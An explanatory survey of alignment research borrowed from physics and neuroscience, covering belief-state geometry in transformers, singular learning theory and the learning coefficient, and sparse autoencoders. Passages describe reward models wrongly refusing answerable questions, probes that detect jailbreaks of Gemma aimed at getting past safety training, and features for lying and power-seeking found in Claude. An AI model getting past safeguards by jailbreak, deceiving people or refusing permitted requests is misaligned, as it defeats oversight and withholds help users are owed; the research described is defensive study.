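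Riechers said machine learning had not been his strength and that he learned it as a fellow at MATS, among people who knew it well. PIBBSS, which brings scientists from other fields into AI safety, supported Shai. The team also relied on TransformerLens, a software library by Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom for looking inside transformers. The Astera Institute now funds Simplex. Astera's interviewer, Mahalingam (2025), describes the company's aim in *Understanding intelligence* as working out how AI systems represent the world.

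The founders gave this account while they were looking for collaborators, but the physics behind it is easy to trace. Mess3 comes from a 2017 paper by Marzen and Crutchfield in *Physical Review E*.

ML researchers had many of the same ideas. Filan asked what the theory added to ordinary Bayesian statistics, and Riechers answered that Bayes' rule doesn't specify what to hold beliefs about. That is true, but AI planning researchers already had an answer for agents that cannot see the full state of their surroundings. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra explained in 1998 that such an agent can keep a probability for each hidden state. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a transformer on moves in the board game Othello and recovered the state of the board from its activations. Xie and colleagues also argued that year that language models learn from their prompts by a kind of Bayesian inference.

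None of this work seems to have predicted the shape of the activations. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), which reviews both lines of research, credits Shai and colleagues with showing it first. ML researchers would probably have found beliefs in activations eventually, since they were already finding representations of game boards there. But the fractal came from plotting every belief that an observer could reach, which physicists had been doing for years and ML researchers had less reason to do.

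### How attention approximates the update

The 2024 experiments showed that the beliefs were present but not how the network computed them. The update formula calculates each belief from the one before, but attention handles all the earlier tokens at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues examined how one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 compute beliefs without updating them in sequence.

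They found that attention starts from the belief of an observer who has seen nothing, and adds a separate correction for each token:

belief after attention = starting belief + Σ (1 − 3x)ⁿ · (correction for the token n places back)

Here x is the chance of moving to each of the other two states. If x is 0.15, each step back multiplies a token's influence by 0.55, so old evidence fades quickly. The sum is only an approximation, because it ignores how tokens change each other's meaning, and it produces a fractal visibly different from the correct one. The feed-forward component then bends this fractal into nearly the right shape, though Piotrowski and colleagues did not fully work out how.

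The formula also led to a prediction they could check. If x is greater than 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, so the corrections must alternate in sign from one position to the next. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single attention head should fail. As expected, the one-head network captured the geometry incompletely and predicted worse. With two heads, the network used one for the positive corrections and the other for the negative ones. Mateusz Piotrowski, working at MATS, discovered the algorithm and ran most of the experiments. The founders divided the work as they had earlier, with Riechers leading on the mathematics and Shai supervising. Filan, who had interviewed the founders, managed the project and is also an author.

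Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) took a machine-learning approach to the sequence problem in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*. They argue that a transformer can approximate a whole chain of belief updates with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the prompt's length.

### Several sources at once

Real training data come from many sources, and an observer has to work out which source produced the data it sees. Ray and colleagues illustrate this with two biased coins. Coin A lands heads three times in four and coin B once in four, and somebody picks one at random. After two heads, the odds are 9 to 1 that it is A. If each source also has hidden states, the observer needs a belief about the source and, for each source, a belief about its state.

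They trained a transformer on sequences that each came from one of two Mess3 processes with different settings. The theory predicts one fractal per source, which grows with evidence for that source and shrinks towards a point with evidence against it. A linear map recovered the beliefs on new sequences with an R² of about 0.985.

This experiment avoids the weakness of the original Mess3 test. Beliefs about six hidden states vary in five dimensions, while the probabilities of three tokens vary in only two, so the network had stored far more than its next-token probabilities. But a linear map fitted to an untrained network scored about 0.45, so a moderate score on this kind of probe is weak evidence by itself. The geometry also appeared most clearly when training began from unusually small weights.

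### Too many states for the residual stream

The processes studied in 2024 had five or fewer hidden states. A machine that could generate all the text on the internet would need an enormous number, and Shai told Filan that the full geometry of its belief states would not come close to fitting in the residual stream of even the largest model. Language models would therefore have to compress this geometry if they represent it at all.

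Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues offer a partial answer in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026). They ran five independent processes and merged their outputs into single tokens. The network was not told that each token had five parts. Each process has three dimensions of hidden state, so a joint belief needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. The network used about 10, and larger networks with room for all 242 behaved similarly. When the processes were not quite independent, networks still learned the separate beliefs first, even though this made their predictions less accurate, and only gradually added dimensions. This would solve the problem for language if text breaks down into nearly independent parts, which nobody has established.

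In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Levinson searched for belief geometry in Google's Gemma-2-9B, with support from Simplex. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Levinson grouped related items and found 13 groups whose activity seemed to fill a simplex. If a group encodes a belief, a position inside the simplex should predict the next token better than any single item. Five of the 13 passed this test on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

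One of the five seems to track whether a text is in the first or third person. Pushing the activations towards a corner of its simplex tended to change the model's output accordingly, with a score of 0.419. But one of the random groups scored 0.358 on the same test, and Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, a Columbia University study, Jerpelea (2026) created realistic text with a known hidden variable. While a language model wrote ordinary prose, Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the nudge occasionally switched to a neighbouring one. A small transformer trained on this text tracked the ideal belief about the current direction with an R² of 0.49. A control network, trained on text in which the direction jumped at random, reached 0.41. Most of the score therefore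 came from recognising the current nudge, and Jerpelea attributes the remaining 0.08 to the transformer having learned how the hidden variable moves.

The strongest results in full-sized language models come from Balcells and colleagues, a group that includes both founders. They gave six open models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, 20,000-token prompts generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of these processes themselves, so the language models' training data was unlikely to include them. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. When they replaced a belief in the activations with a different one, the model's predictions moved towards those the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

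The prompts were still strings made from two or three distinct letters, generated by processes chosen to have an interesting geometry. The models typically predicted about as well as a simple predictor that looks only at the last three to five tokens. Balcells and colleagues also acknowledge that the interventions may have worked by changing only the part of the belief that determines the next-token prediction. If so, the interventions would not show that a model uses the rest of the belief.

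## Singular learning theory: from algebraic geometry to measuring training

Belief-state geometry is a pattern in a network's activations, whereas singular learning theory deals with the weights and how far they can move before the network gets worse at its task. Sumio Watanabe set out the theory in a 2009 book that uses algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by equations. A group of mathematicians and physicists later used the theory to measure how networks change during training.

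### Why ordinary statistics fails

Much of classical statistics assumes that a model is regular, meaning that different parameter settings give different predictions and every small change to the parameters alters the predictions at a measurable rate. The posterior is the probability a Bayesian gives each setting after seeing the data. In a regular model with enough data, it forms a bell curve around a single best setting.

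Neural networks break both rules. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input x by one weight and then by another, so that its output is w₁w₂x. Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ doesn't change the output. If the right output is always zero, every setting with w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0 is perfect. These settings form two lines that cross at the origin. Mathematicians call the crossing a singular point because the shape is not smooth there, and no bell curve fits that shape.

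Watanabe got around this by using the resolution of singularities, a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. It supplies new coordinates in which the loss near a singular point becomes a simple product of powers, so that volumes can be calculated. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues note in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) that Watanabe was the first to use the theorem for this purpose.

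### The free energy formula

The free energy of a region of weight space measures how little of the posterior lies there. It is minus the logarithm of the region's share, up to a constant that is the same for every region. For a region around a good setting of the weights, after n training examples, Watanabe's formula is

F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

Here L is the average loss at that setting, λ is the learning coefficient, and m is the multiplicity, a whole number that makes a smaller correction. The terms left out do not grow with n.

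The learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the volume of good parameter settings shrinks as the allowed loss falls. The volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the best is roughly proportional to ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1) when ε is small. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting twice as close to the truth. In a regular model with d parameters, each parameter contributes 1/2, so λ = d/2, but λ can be much smaller in a singular model.

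The two-weight network shows the difference. Its loss is proportional to w₁²w₂². If both weights lie between 0 and 1, the settings with w₁²w₂² ≤ ε are those with w₁w₂ ≤ √ε, and their area is

√ε + ∫ (√ε / w₁) dw₁ = √ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)), with the integral running from √ε to 1

For small ε the logarithmic term dominates, which leaves ½ ε^(1/2) log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A regular two-parameter model might have the loss w₁² + w₂². Its good settings fill a quarter-circle of area πε/4, so λ = 1 and m = 1. With ε = 0.0001, about 5.6% of the square is good enough for the singular model, compared with less than 0.008% for the regular one.

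If two solutions have equal loss, the posterior therefore concentrates on the one with the lower λ. If the more complex solution has a lower loss, the posterior eventually shifts to it, because n grows faster than log n. For example, if its loss is lower by 0.01 and its λ is higher by 10, the shift happens at about 9,100 examples, ignoring the smaller terms. The shift is sudden because the posterior depends exponentially on the free energy, and researchers call it a Bayesian phase transition.

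### How the theory reached alignment

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who works on algebraic geometry and mathematical logic, established the agenda that brought singular learning theory into alignment research. A conference on the subject took place in Berkeley in the summer of 2023, and that October a new nonprofit, Timaeus, announced that it would pursue the agenda.

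According to Timaeus's announcement, two of its three founders, Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden, have master's degrees in theoretical physics from the University of Amsterdam, and the third, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, was a doctoral student with a background in mathematics. Hoogland had co-founded a health-technology company and then attended MATS, while van Wingerden had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm. Gietelink Oldenziel also pressed Riechers and Shai to apply computational mechanics to transformers. Neither Murfet nor any of the three founders had trained mainly in ML.

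They called their approach developmental interpretability. The idea is to understand a network by studying how it changes during training, much as biologists learn about an animal from its embryo. If important structures form in phase transitions, a developer who could detect them might prevent dangerous abilities or values from developing. The founders acknowledged that nobody knew how common such transitions were.

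The mathematics came from outside ML, but ML researchers already had several related ideas. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues connected a network's complexity with how far it can be compressed, and in 1992 David MacKay counted the effective number of parameters that the data determine. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) shows that the standard estimate of λ equals half of MacKay's number if the loss around the trained weights is a simple quadratic bowl. The new theory therefore adds most where the loss is not a bowl, as at the crossing of the two lines.

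### Estimating the local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, or LLC, is the value of λ around one particular setting of the weights, such as the one that training has reached. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a large transformer. Edmund Lau and colleagues, including Murfet, introduced a way to estimate it in 2023:

1. Start from the trained weights w*.
2. Take many small steps that lower the loss, adding random noise to each one and a weak pull back towards w*. The method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, is an ML technique from 2011.
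3. Average the loss over the settings visited, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ, where β controls how strongly the loss holds the wandering weights in place.

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at w*)

A direction in which the loss rises as the square of the distance moved contributes 1/2 to the ideal value of the local learning coefficient (LLC). A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power contributes 1/4, and one in which the loss does not change contributes nothing. The LLC is therefore a weighted count of the directions in which changing the model's parameters raises the loss.

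In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (ICLR 2025), Wang, Hoogland and colleagues applied the local learning coefficient to parts of a network. They studied a transformer with no feed-forward components and two layers of eight attention heads each (units that each move information between positions in their own way). To measure one head, they varied its weights and kept all the others fixed.

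The heads' estimates started out similar and separated during training. When Wang and colleagues automatically grouped the heads by the shape of their curves, the groups matched the functions other methods had identified. In the second layer, heads with low values followed simple rules. Induction heads, for example, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Heads with high values had memorised common word sequences, and those that had memorised more sequences tended to have higher values.

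They could also change the text on which they measured the loss. Two induction heads had almost the same value on ordinary training text, but one scored clearly higher on computer code, which suggested that it had specialised. When they switched off each head in turn, the predictions that worsened most without the head that scored higher on code did involve more punctuation and special characters. The measurements also led them to a previously unknown circuit, in which heads in both layers work together to predict longer memorised sequences.

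In a February 2025 review, Timaeus reported scaling the method to models with billions of parameters. A few hundred samples from a handful of runs often gave consistent results, even for large models. Urdshals and colleagues then applied it to models with up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open models released with copies saved throughout training. The largest model with published measurements of this general kind seems to have 9 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026.

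### Changing the training data

Later work relies on a quantity from physics called a susceptibility. In a magnet, it is the change in magnetisation caused by a small change in the surrounding field. In a network, it is the change in some property φ, such as the loss attributable to one attention head, if one training example counted slightly more. The noisy samples used for the LLC are enough to estimate it, without any retraining:

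χ = −Cov(φ, loss on that example − average loss)

In *Towards Spectroscopy* (January 2026), Gordon, Baker and colleagues measured how each attention head in the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, responds to 780,000 tokens in context. The responses formed 510 interpretable clusters, including one for commas in lists of email addresses and one for words such as "thus" and "therefore". About half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a larger Pythia model. The clusters stayed coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

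Wang and Murfet ran the calculation backwards, which they call patterning. If a table χ gives the change in the model's properties for each change in the data, its pseudo-inverse χ† gives the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired change in the model:

change in data = χ† × desired change in properties

In a small language model, they used this to pick out the tokens most closely tied to induction heads. Training without those tokens almost entirely prevented the heads from forming. Quadrupling the tokens' weight made the heads form sooner and often produced three instead of the usual one or two.

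In their second experiment, they trained small transformers to judge whether strings of parentheses were correctly nested, but left out every incorrectly nested string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A network could therefore succeed in training either by checking the nesting or by counting. They then tested the networks on the omitted strings, all of which a counting network would wrongly accept. Across 100 networks trained on the original data, average accuracy on these strings was 31%. It fell to 0.4% when they added almost-nested strings to the training data, which was supposed to favour counting by raising the LLC of the nesting solution.

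Adding strings with almost equal counts, which was meant to favour nesting, raised it to 50%. Wang and Murfet had planned to do this by raising the LLC of the counting solution, but the LLC of both solutions fell, and nesting's fell further. They suggest that the change in the data was too large for a formula that holds only for small changes.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, replaces the loss. The theorem requires that no episode can earn more reward than the best policy earns on average, which holds in an environment without randomness if the network can represent the best policy.

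They tested the prediction on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. In about a third of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The mouse first learned to move up or left at random, then to head for the corner by way of the cheese if possible, and finally to go straight to the cheese. At each change regret dropped sharply and the LLC rose. But in the final stage the LLC drifted down while the behaviour stayed the same, so the measure depends on how the weights encode a policy as well as on what the policy does.

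### Patterning on a 9-billion-parameter model

Reward models, which score answers when developers train a chatbot on human preferences, tend to favour long, elaborately formatted answers. In *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026), Wang, Donoway and Murfet tried to correct this known fault. They trained a reward model from Google's Gemma 2 9B, calculated a weight for each of 74,508 training comparisons, and trained it again.

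Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on test questions where the worse answer was longer or better formatted, and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on questions where the better answer had that advantage. The model had become less biased towards length and formatting, but its overall accuracy hardly changed.

Patterning also had a serious side effect. On questions that a chatbot should answer but might wrongly refuse, accuracy in the easy version fell by 44 points. Patterning gives every comparison its own weight, so Wang and colleagues could look for the comparisons responsible. They suspected 2,112 in which the worse answer was a short refusal, because patterning had lowered the weight of most of them. Restoring their normal weight reversed about two-thirds of the drop without reducing the improvement on biased questions.

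This is the most practical result so far, but methods that need less computation can do about as well. SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features identified by sparse autoencoders and needs no retraining, raised a different reward model's score by up to 13.2 points. Patterning gained 14.2 points and needed about 2,000 hours on high-end GPUs to calculate the susceptibilities. Its target and main test also came from the same benchmark. However, the weights calculated for the 9-billion-parameter model worked almost as well on Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, so one calculation can serve several models.

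### Objections and replies

The formula describes Bayesian learning, but engineers train networks by gradient descent, which follows a single path through the weights. A commenter on Timaeus's launch announcement asked whether anyone had established phase transitions in realistic networks, since an S-shaped loss curve alone proves little. Murfet replied by distinguishing Bayesian transitions, in which the posterior moves from one region to another as data accumulate, from dynamical transitions, in which gradient descent leaves the neighbourhood of one solution for that of another. He agreed that the connection between the two was not obvious, but argued that researchers could look for it by checking whether the LLC is higher after the loss drops. He thought Bayesian transitions in realistic networks were likely but not established.

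Wang and Murfet call the correspondence a hypothesis rather than a theorem, and Elliott and colleagues describe it as an open challenge. The parentheses experiment is probably the best evidence for it, because the networks were trained by ordinary gradient descent and the algorithms they learned shifted in the predicted direction. But the networks were very small, and one of the two interventions worked for an unexpected reason.

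The estimates themselves may be unreliable. The estimator assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely partway through training, and nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer. Wang and Hoogland's team therefore relied only on how its estimates ranked. Urdshals and colleagues offered compressibility as an independent check. They stored the weights of Pythia models at lower and lower precision until the loss had risen by a fixed amount, and found that models with a higher LLC could be compressed less. The relationship was nearly linear over much of training.

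Ji and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, raised a more specific problem in November 2026. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, the standard settings let the random steps move each weight by several times its own size, far enough to change the model's predictions. A pull strong enough to prevent this outweighed the loss, so the estimate reflected only the pull. The compressibility results do not resolve this problem, because they concern whole models and Ji and colleagues measured single components.

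Ji and colleagues then confined the samples to a region where predictions stayed the same, and compared the geometry with a bracket-matching circuit they had identified separately by intervening on the model. Between saved copies of the model, changes in a simple measure of curvature correlated with changes in a component's causal importance, typically at 0.51. Most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. For now, the geometry is of only limited use for locating a particular mechanism in a model of this size.

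No published result seems to have changed how a company trains or checks a deployed model yet. Timaeus said in early 2025 that it first had to verify the basic science and scale up the methods. It hoped to demonstrate concrete safety improvements for frontier models within 6 to 12 months, but the reward-model study, published after that period, used a much smaller model. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, does suggest the LLC as one quantity to track in research on why similar training runs turn out differently.

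The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (2025) makes the longer-term case. It argues that most modern alignment techniques work by shaping the training data. If so, developers need to know how data determine what a model learns internally, since two models can behave identically in tests but differently elsewhere.

In 2026 Murfet, who had given up a tenured post to work on alignment, founded a larger nonprofit, Resolution, with Hoogland, van Wingerden and alignment researchers from UK AISI. The founders wrote that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier. They expect singular learning theory to show when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for. They hope to learn that from research on supervising models more capable than their supervisors.

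## Sparse coding and the brain: what neuroscience gave interpretability

Levinson used sparse autoencoders to search for beliefs in Gemma, and Gordon and colleagues compared their clusters with the features that such autoencoders find. The idea behind sparse autoencoders comes from research on vision. It is probably the idea from neuroscience that alignment researchers have used most, although ML researchers had also known it for years.

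### Edges from photographs

The primary visual cortex is the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Many of its neurons, called simple cells, respond to an edge or bar at one angle and one scale in one small part of the field of view. By the mid-1990s several groups had tried to obtain filters with these properties by training algorithms on photographs, but none had produced a complete set.

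In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, showed that two requirements were enough. The description of an image had to preserve its information, and it had to be sparse, with only a few elements active at a time. They wrote each small patch of an image, I, as a sum of patterns φᵢ with weights aᵢ. Leaving out a scaling constant, they then minimised

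E = Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ)

The first term adds up the squared error over all the pixels. The second penalizes activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. One of the penalties they tried was the absolute value, S(a) = |a|. Under this penalty, a single pattern with weight 1 has a penalty of 1. If two patterns at right angles contribute equally to the same total length, each has a weight of about 0.71, and their combined penalty is about 1.41. The algorithm therefore favours patterns that can describe a common structure on their own.

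Olshausen and Field, then in Cornell's psychology department, trained 192 initially random patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of the American northwest. After about 400,000 patches, most of the patterns had turned into short edges at various positions, angles and scales. They closely resembled the patterns that simple cells respond to but were less elongated, averaging 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about 2 for the cells. Principal component analysis, the standard way to find the directions in which data vary most, had produced patterns that spread across the whole patch and mostly didn't match the response of any known cell.

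The result doesn't prove that the cortex uses this method, and Olshausen and Field pointed out that it left other properties of simple cells unexplained, such as their sensitivity to the direction of movement.

### The same objective inside a language model

Interpretability researchers had a similar problem with artificial neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) described a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their favoured explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. If only a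 few concepts are active at once, they rarely interfere with one another.

If the hypothesis is right, an activation vector resembles an image patch, because both are sums of a few items from a long, unknown list. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), Olshausen and Field had already examined lists longer than the number of dimensions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, cited that paper as a source of their method. Their autoencoder takes an activation vector x and computes

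c = ReLU(Mx + b)
x̂ = Σ cᵢfᵢ
loss = |x − x̂|² + α Σ |cᵢ|

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each fᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, usually called a feature, and cᵢ measures how active it is. The loss is the 1996 objective, with activations in place of pixels and the absolute value as the penalty.

The main difference is that Olshausen and Field searched for the best weights for each image separately, whereas a sparse autoencoder computes them in one step. This takes little enough computation that the autoencoder can be trained on billions of examples. Bricken and colleagues also preferred it because a more powerful search might recover features that the language model itself could not access.

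### From one layer to Claude

Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly with two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. To score a feature, they had GPT-4 describe it from samples of text, then use that description to predict how active the feature would be on other samples. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Individual scores varied a lot, from −0.11 to 0.57 among the first five features in one dictionary. On average the features scored higher than single neurons, principal components and other standard decompositions, but the advantage shrank in later layers and had nearly vanished by the last.

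They also tested whether the features affected the model's behaviour. In a sentence where Alice gives a snack to Bob, they edited activations along chosen directions to make the model predict another name. Achieving the same effect required editing fewer sparse features than principal components.

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors and focused on one dictionary of 4,096 features. Team member Adam Jermyn scored the interpretability of features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score out of 14 was 12 for samples from features and 0 for neurons, meaning he could not form any hypothesis about the typical neuron. When the team replaced the neurons' activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in loss that those neurons normally provide.

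A dictionary of 512 features contained one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, this feature split into three, for letters, for digits and for base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The split revealed a distinction nobody had been looking for, but it also meant that the number of features depended on the size of the dictionary, so the method did not produce a fixed list of the model's concepts.

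Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) then tested the method on a commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, they trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest, which had about a million features.

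Many features responded to the same idea in several languages, and even in images, although the autoencoders had been trained only on text. When asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the model used features for Bryant, the Los Angeles Lakers, Los Angeles, California and capitals. Switching these off had the largest effects on its answer, Sacramento. Templeton and colleagues also found features for lying and power-seeking, but warned against drawing strong conclusions from them, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying itself.

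A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced those steps in *Circuit Tracing* using a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. It learns to reproduce what the feed-forward components do to activations, rather than the activations themselves, and each of its features can contribute to every later layer. The researchers could then draw a graph of which features influenced which others. For example, when a model completed an acronym for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", they traced separate paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the output "DAG".

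The largest transcoder reproduced an 18-layer test model's most likely next token on half of a varied set of prompts. For any single prompt, the researchers can add the error back so that the outputs match exactly, but this doesn't guarantee that the mechanisms match. They tested the mechanisms by changing features, and the effects mostly matched the graphs. The graphs also leave out why attention moves information from one position to another. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations later replicated and extended the method in a joint report on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features.

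### Who brought the idea

Trenton Bricken first implemented sparse autoencoders at Anthropic and argued for using them. His doctorate is in systems biology, but he is the closest to a neuroscientist among the main contributors of 2023. Tom Henighan, who led the project, has a doctorate in physics, and Jermyn was an astrophysicist. Batson counts as a mathematician and Olah as ML-trained. Bruno Olshausen commented on a draft.

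Neuroscientists played a larger part in circuit tracing. Jack Lindsey has a doctorate in theoretical neuroscience from Columbia, and Nicholas Turner had worked on mapping the connections between brain cells at Princeton. Ameisen and colleagues trace their use of the word "feature" partly to the "feature detectors" of neuroscience.

But sparse coding was already used in machine learning, so interpretability researchers did not need a neuroscientist to introduce it. In 2006 Honglak Lee and colleagues published efficient algorithms for sparse coding at a machine learning conference. Others applied it to word embeddings, the vectors that language models use for words, before Yun and colleagues applied it to a transformer in 2021. Bricken and colleagues credit Lee Sharkey and his co-authors with focusing on sparse autoencoders in 2022, when Anthropic still considered them one of several options.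 One co-author, Beren Millidge, had worked on both machine learning and computational neuroscience. Cunningham's group then built on Sharkey's work and, in parallel with Anthropic, reached much the same results.

Neuroscientists in the 1990s supplied the sparse coding objective and a striking demonstration of it. By 2022 both were widely known, and the harder part was getting the method to work at scale. The contribution statement in Anthropic's paper stresses how much effort Bricken and Adly Templeton spent adjusting algorithms and settings, and the paper predicted that further progress would depend largely on engineering.

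### Simple probes do better at a practical task

Nobody knows the true list of concepts in a language model, so researchers cannot check a dictionary against it. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda, chose a test that did not require such a list. They tried to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including those that came with a jailbreak, a text designed to get past the model's safety training.

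The team expected a linear probe to do well on requests like those in its training data. But because a probe can use every number in the activations, they thought it might pick up accidental patterns and fail on new jailbreaks. A detector built from a few sparse features should be less likely to make such mistakes, if the features match concepts the model uses.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on jailbreaks absent from its training data. A single sparse feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder lost some of the relevant information.

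The features did help in one way, by showing the team that harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. The team could then correct the data before the comparison. Smith and colleagues admit that this correction may have helped the linear probe. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could reveal such problems about as well.

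The DeepMind team gave lower priority to improving sparse autoencoders, partly because other groups had reported similar disappointments. In December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described a wider move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems whose solutions the team could test on current models.

The evidence was still mixed in late 2026. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 138 studies and concluded that much of the disagreement comes from treating different achievements as the same. A feature may have a clear meaning without being part of the mechanism that produces an answer, and it may be useful for controlling a model even if researchers have misunderstood it.

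They also report results that should worry users of the method. In one study of steering a model towards a chosen language, a simple average difference between activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for the version based on sparse features, though the two used different layers. In several other tests, autoencoders trained on networks with random weights got interpretability scores similar to those for trained networks. Bricken and colleagues had run the same control in 2023 and saw a clear difference when they read the features themselves, so the similar scores may be partly due to automatic scoring.

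Even so, researchers still work on sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's June 2026 research update included work by its fellows on a new "turn-averaged" version and described sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool. They seem most useful for exploration, when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for. If researchers have a specific target and labelled examples, a linear probe takes less compute and usually works at least as well.

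### What the brain analogy leaves out

Interpretability researchers borrow other methods from neuroscience besides sparse coding. They record activity, look for neurons that respond to particular things and switch parts off to see what fails. Shai designed his interpretability experiments much as he had designed his experiments on rats. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how much such methods reveal about a system that people already understand. Their paper, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, examined a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip, while it ran three video games.

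Jonas and Kording disabled each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn. In 1,565 cases nothing changed, and in 1,560 all three games failed. The rest affected only one or two games. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs performs some elementary operation that the other games happen not to depend on, but by the logic of many brain studies it might be called a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, as a visual neuron's might, although those transistors had no special role in producing the picture. Their analyses found plenty of structure but did not recover how the chip processes information, which is already known.

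Artificial networks are much easier to study than brains. Researchers can record every neuron, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out. This is a common reply to Jonas and Kording, but they had the same complete access to their simulated chip. They lacked the right units of analysis and a good theory of what the parts were for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find better units than neurons, so they address the first problem more directly than complete recording does. The dispute over group multiplication shows that the second problem remains even in a tiny network whose weights are all visible.

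Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard's Kempner Institute with a doctorate in computer science, looks to evolutionary biology instead. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she argues that most researchers examine only the finished model, so they learn how it works but not why it came to work that way. An evolutionary biologist would ask whether a structure still does anything or is left over from an earlier stage.

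Her example is an image classifier in which some neurons respond strongly to only one category, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, even though they look essential. She is probably referring to a 2020 study by Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos. If so, some of the best evidence against relying on selective neurons came from two researchers with doctorates in neuroscience, the field that made such neurons famous.

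Saphra accepts that switching a neuron off can show that it matters, but argues that the resulting damage may come from the neuron's interactions with the rest of the network. Watching a structure and an ability appear together in training gives additional evidence that they are connected, especially if it happens in many training runs. Her approach resembles Timaeus's developmental interpretability, but it requires copies of the model saved during training. Companies rarely share these, so few outsiders can apply it to the largest models.

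### Byrnes on how a brain-like AI would acquire motives

Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, uses neuroscience to reason about AI systems that do not exist yet. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a 2022 essay series, he asks what an AI would want if it learned roughly the way the brain does.

He divides the brain into two systems. The larger one includes the cortex, makes up well over 90% of the brain's volume and, in his view, begins life with no useful knowledge of the world. The smaller one, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely specified by genes and produces hunger, pain and basic reward signals.

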